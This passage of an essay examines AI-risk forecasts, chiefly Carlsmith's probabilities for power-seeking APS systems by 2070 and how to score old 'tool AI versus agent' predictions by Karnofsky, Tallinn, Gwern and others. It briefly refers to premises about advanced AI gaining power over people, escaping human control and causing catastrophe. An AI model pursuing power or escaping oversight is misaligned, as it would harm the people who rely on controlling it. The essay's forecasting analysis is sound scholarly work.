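- Strategic awareness: those models represent, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

This definition falls between the other two. An APS system has to be much more capable than a program that can buy headphones, but it doesn't have to be better than people at everything, as Karnofsky's AGI does.

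Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that such systems would become feasible by 2070 and, if they did, an 80 percent chance that there would be strong incentives to build and deploy them. For the second estimate, he considered how useful they would be, whether the available techniques would favour them, and whether planning might emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. Together the two figures give a 52 percent chance that APS systems are feasible and strongly attractive by 2070. His other four premises, which concern how such systems could escape human control and what would follow, lower this to the roughly 5 percent chance of catastrophe that he first published. In May 2022 he raised his estimate of catastrophe to more than 10 percent.

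He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right. He added that his main arguments didn't depend on when the systems appeared. So 2070 is a sensible horizon for thinking about the risk but a very weak guide to the next few years.

To see how weak this evidence is, suppose that APS systems have the same chance of becoming feasible each year until they do. A 65 percent chance over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070 is then about 2.1 percent a year, or about 10 percent for the five years from 2022 to 2026. If those five years passed without an APS system, the chance for the remaining 44 years would still be 61 percent, only four points lower.

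Carlsmith didn't say that his 65 percent chance of APS systems by 2070 was spread evenly over the years. One forecaster might expect them before 2030 or not at all, and another might expect them only in the 2060s. Both could give Carlsmith's estimate but expect very different developments by 2026.

An early arrival would also be consistent with his forecast. By late 2026, there was a good case that the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had advanced capability, since they had outdone mathematicians at a form of scientific research. They also carried out their own plans. Whether they had strategic awareness is much harder to establish, because we would need to know what they represented about power. If they did have it, Carlsmith's first premise came true 44 years before his deadline; otherwise, it could still come true in that time.

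We can't infer a lag from his figure for incentives either. The 80 percent is the chance that the incentive exists by 2070, not a measure of how long people would take to act on it. A company can have a strong incentive to deploy a system and still wait for regulators, customers or its own safety tests.

### Choosing the clock afterwards

A reader in 2026 can make almost any of these arguments look good by choosing its clock after the fact. For example, if agents appeared soon after language models did, the reader can measure Tallinn's prediction by the task clock and call him right. They can also measure Karnofsky's by the AGI clock and, if most people still supervise their AI closely, say that it's too early to test his prediction.

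One way to limit this is to look at how people judged timing before they knew how language models would turn out. Yudkowsky endorsed a commenter's 2012 summary of *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. The commenter wrote that most modern AI applications don't involve human input, "so it's not obvious that AGI ...", which draws a conclusion about AGI from existing software. Another commenter also argued from existing software but reached the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that a vision program takes in an image and only returns a label, and that a tool AI that makes predictions could work like that too.

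A participant in the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* considered a claim that falls somewhere between the clocks, that "almost all powerful AIs constructed in the near future will be tool-style systems". They became less confident in it as they defined "tool" and "agent" more precisely. "Powerful" could mean much less than AGI, and "in the near future" is one of the few hints that anyone in 2012 expected the claim to be tested soon.

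Most later contributions before 2022 counted the lag from the arrival of AGI. The AI in *Tools want to become agents* was "smart, potentially powerful, and could self-improve", a description that doesn't fit a simple tool such as a route planner. In 2019, Drexler wrote that people had commonly imagined AGI agents emerging into a world with only weak AI to help against them. He was criticising that picture, but his criticism is evidence that others in the debate held it.

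By April 2023, people had come to read the debate as usually being about language models, although GPT-4 was nowhere near the AGI that Karnofsky had described. When West asked whether anyone could score the old predictions, one person credited Karnofsky with "sort of foreseeing the generative AI boom" but judged that Gwern was winning. The new reading is understandable, since language models were the first software that could do many different jobs, but people adopted it only after they had seen those models.

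Kokotajlo's reply to West offers a reasonable compromise. His five-year test applied to whichever systems were the "most-AGI-ish" at the time, so we can check the result without first deciding whether AGI has arrived. The deadline is April 2028. But the test is his own, so we can't use it to set a deadline for Karnofsky or Tallinn, who never accepted it.

The contemporary evidence therefore favours the AGI clock for Karnofsky's default picture, Tallinn's master program and Armstrong's argument, while Drexler's order of events applies only once superintelligence exists. Gwern's economic argument fits the task clock best, because he based it on narrow systems years before GPT-3. Yudkowsky's examples and Drexler's remarks about tactical decisions also fit the task clock. On this reading, however, Gwern's clock had already started when he wrote, because trading firms were using agents before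 2012. Part of what looks like a forecast was therefore a description of the present.

A reader has to date the lags the same way for every prediction, even when the result is inconvenient. Someone who excuses Karnofsky because AGI hasn't arrived can't also count AutoGPT in Tallinn's favor, since both men were arguing about the same hypothetical machine.
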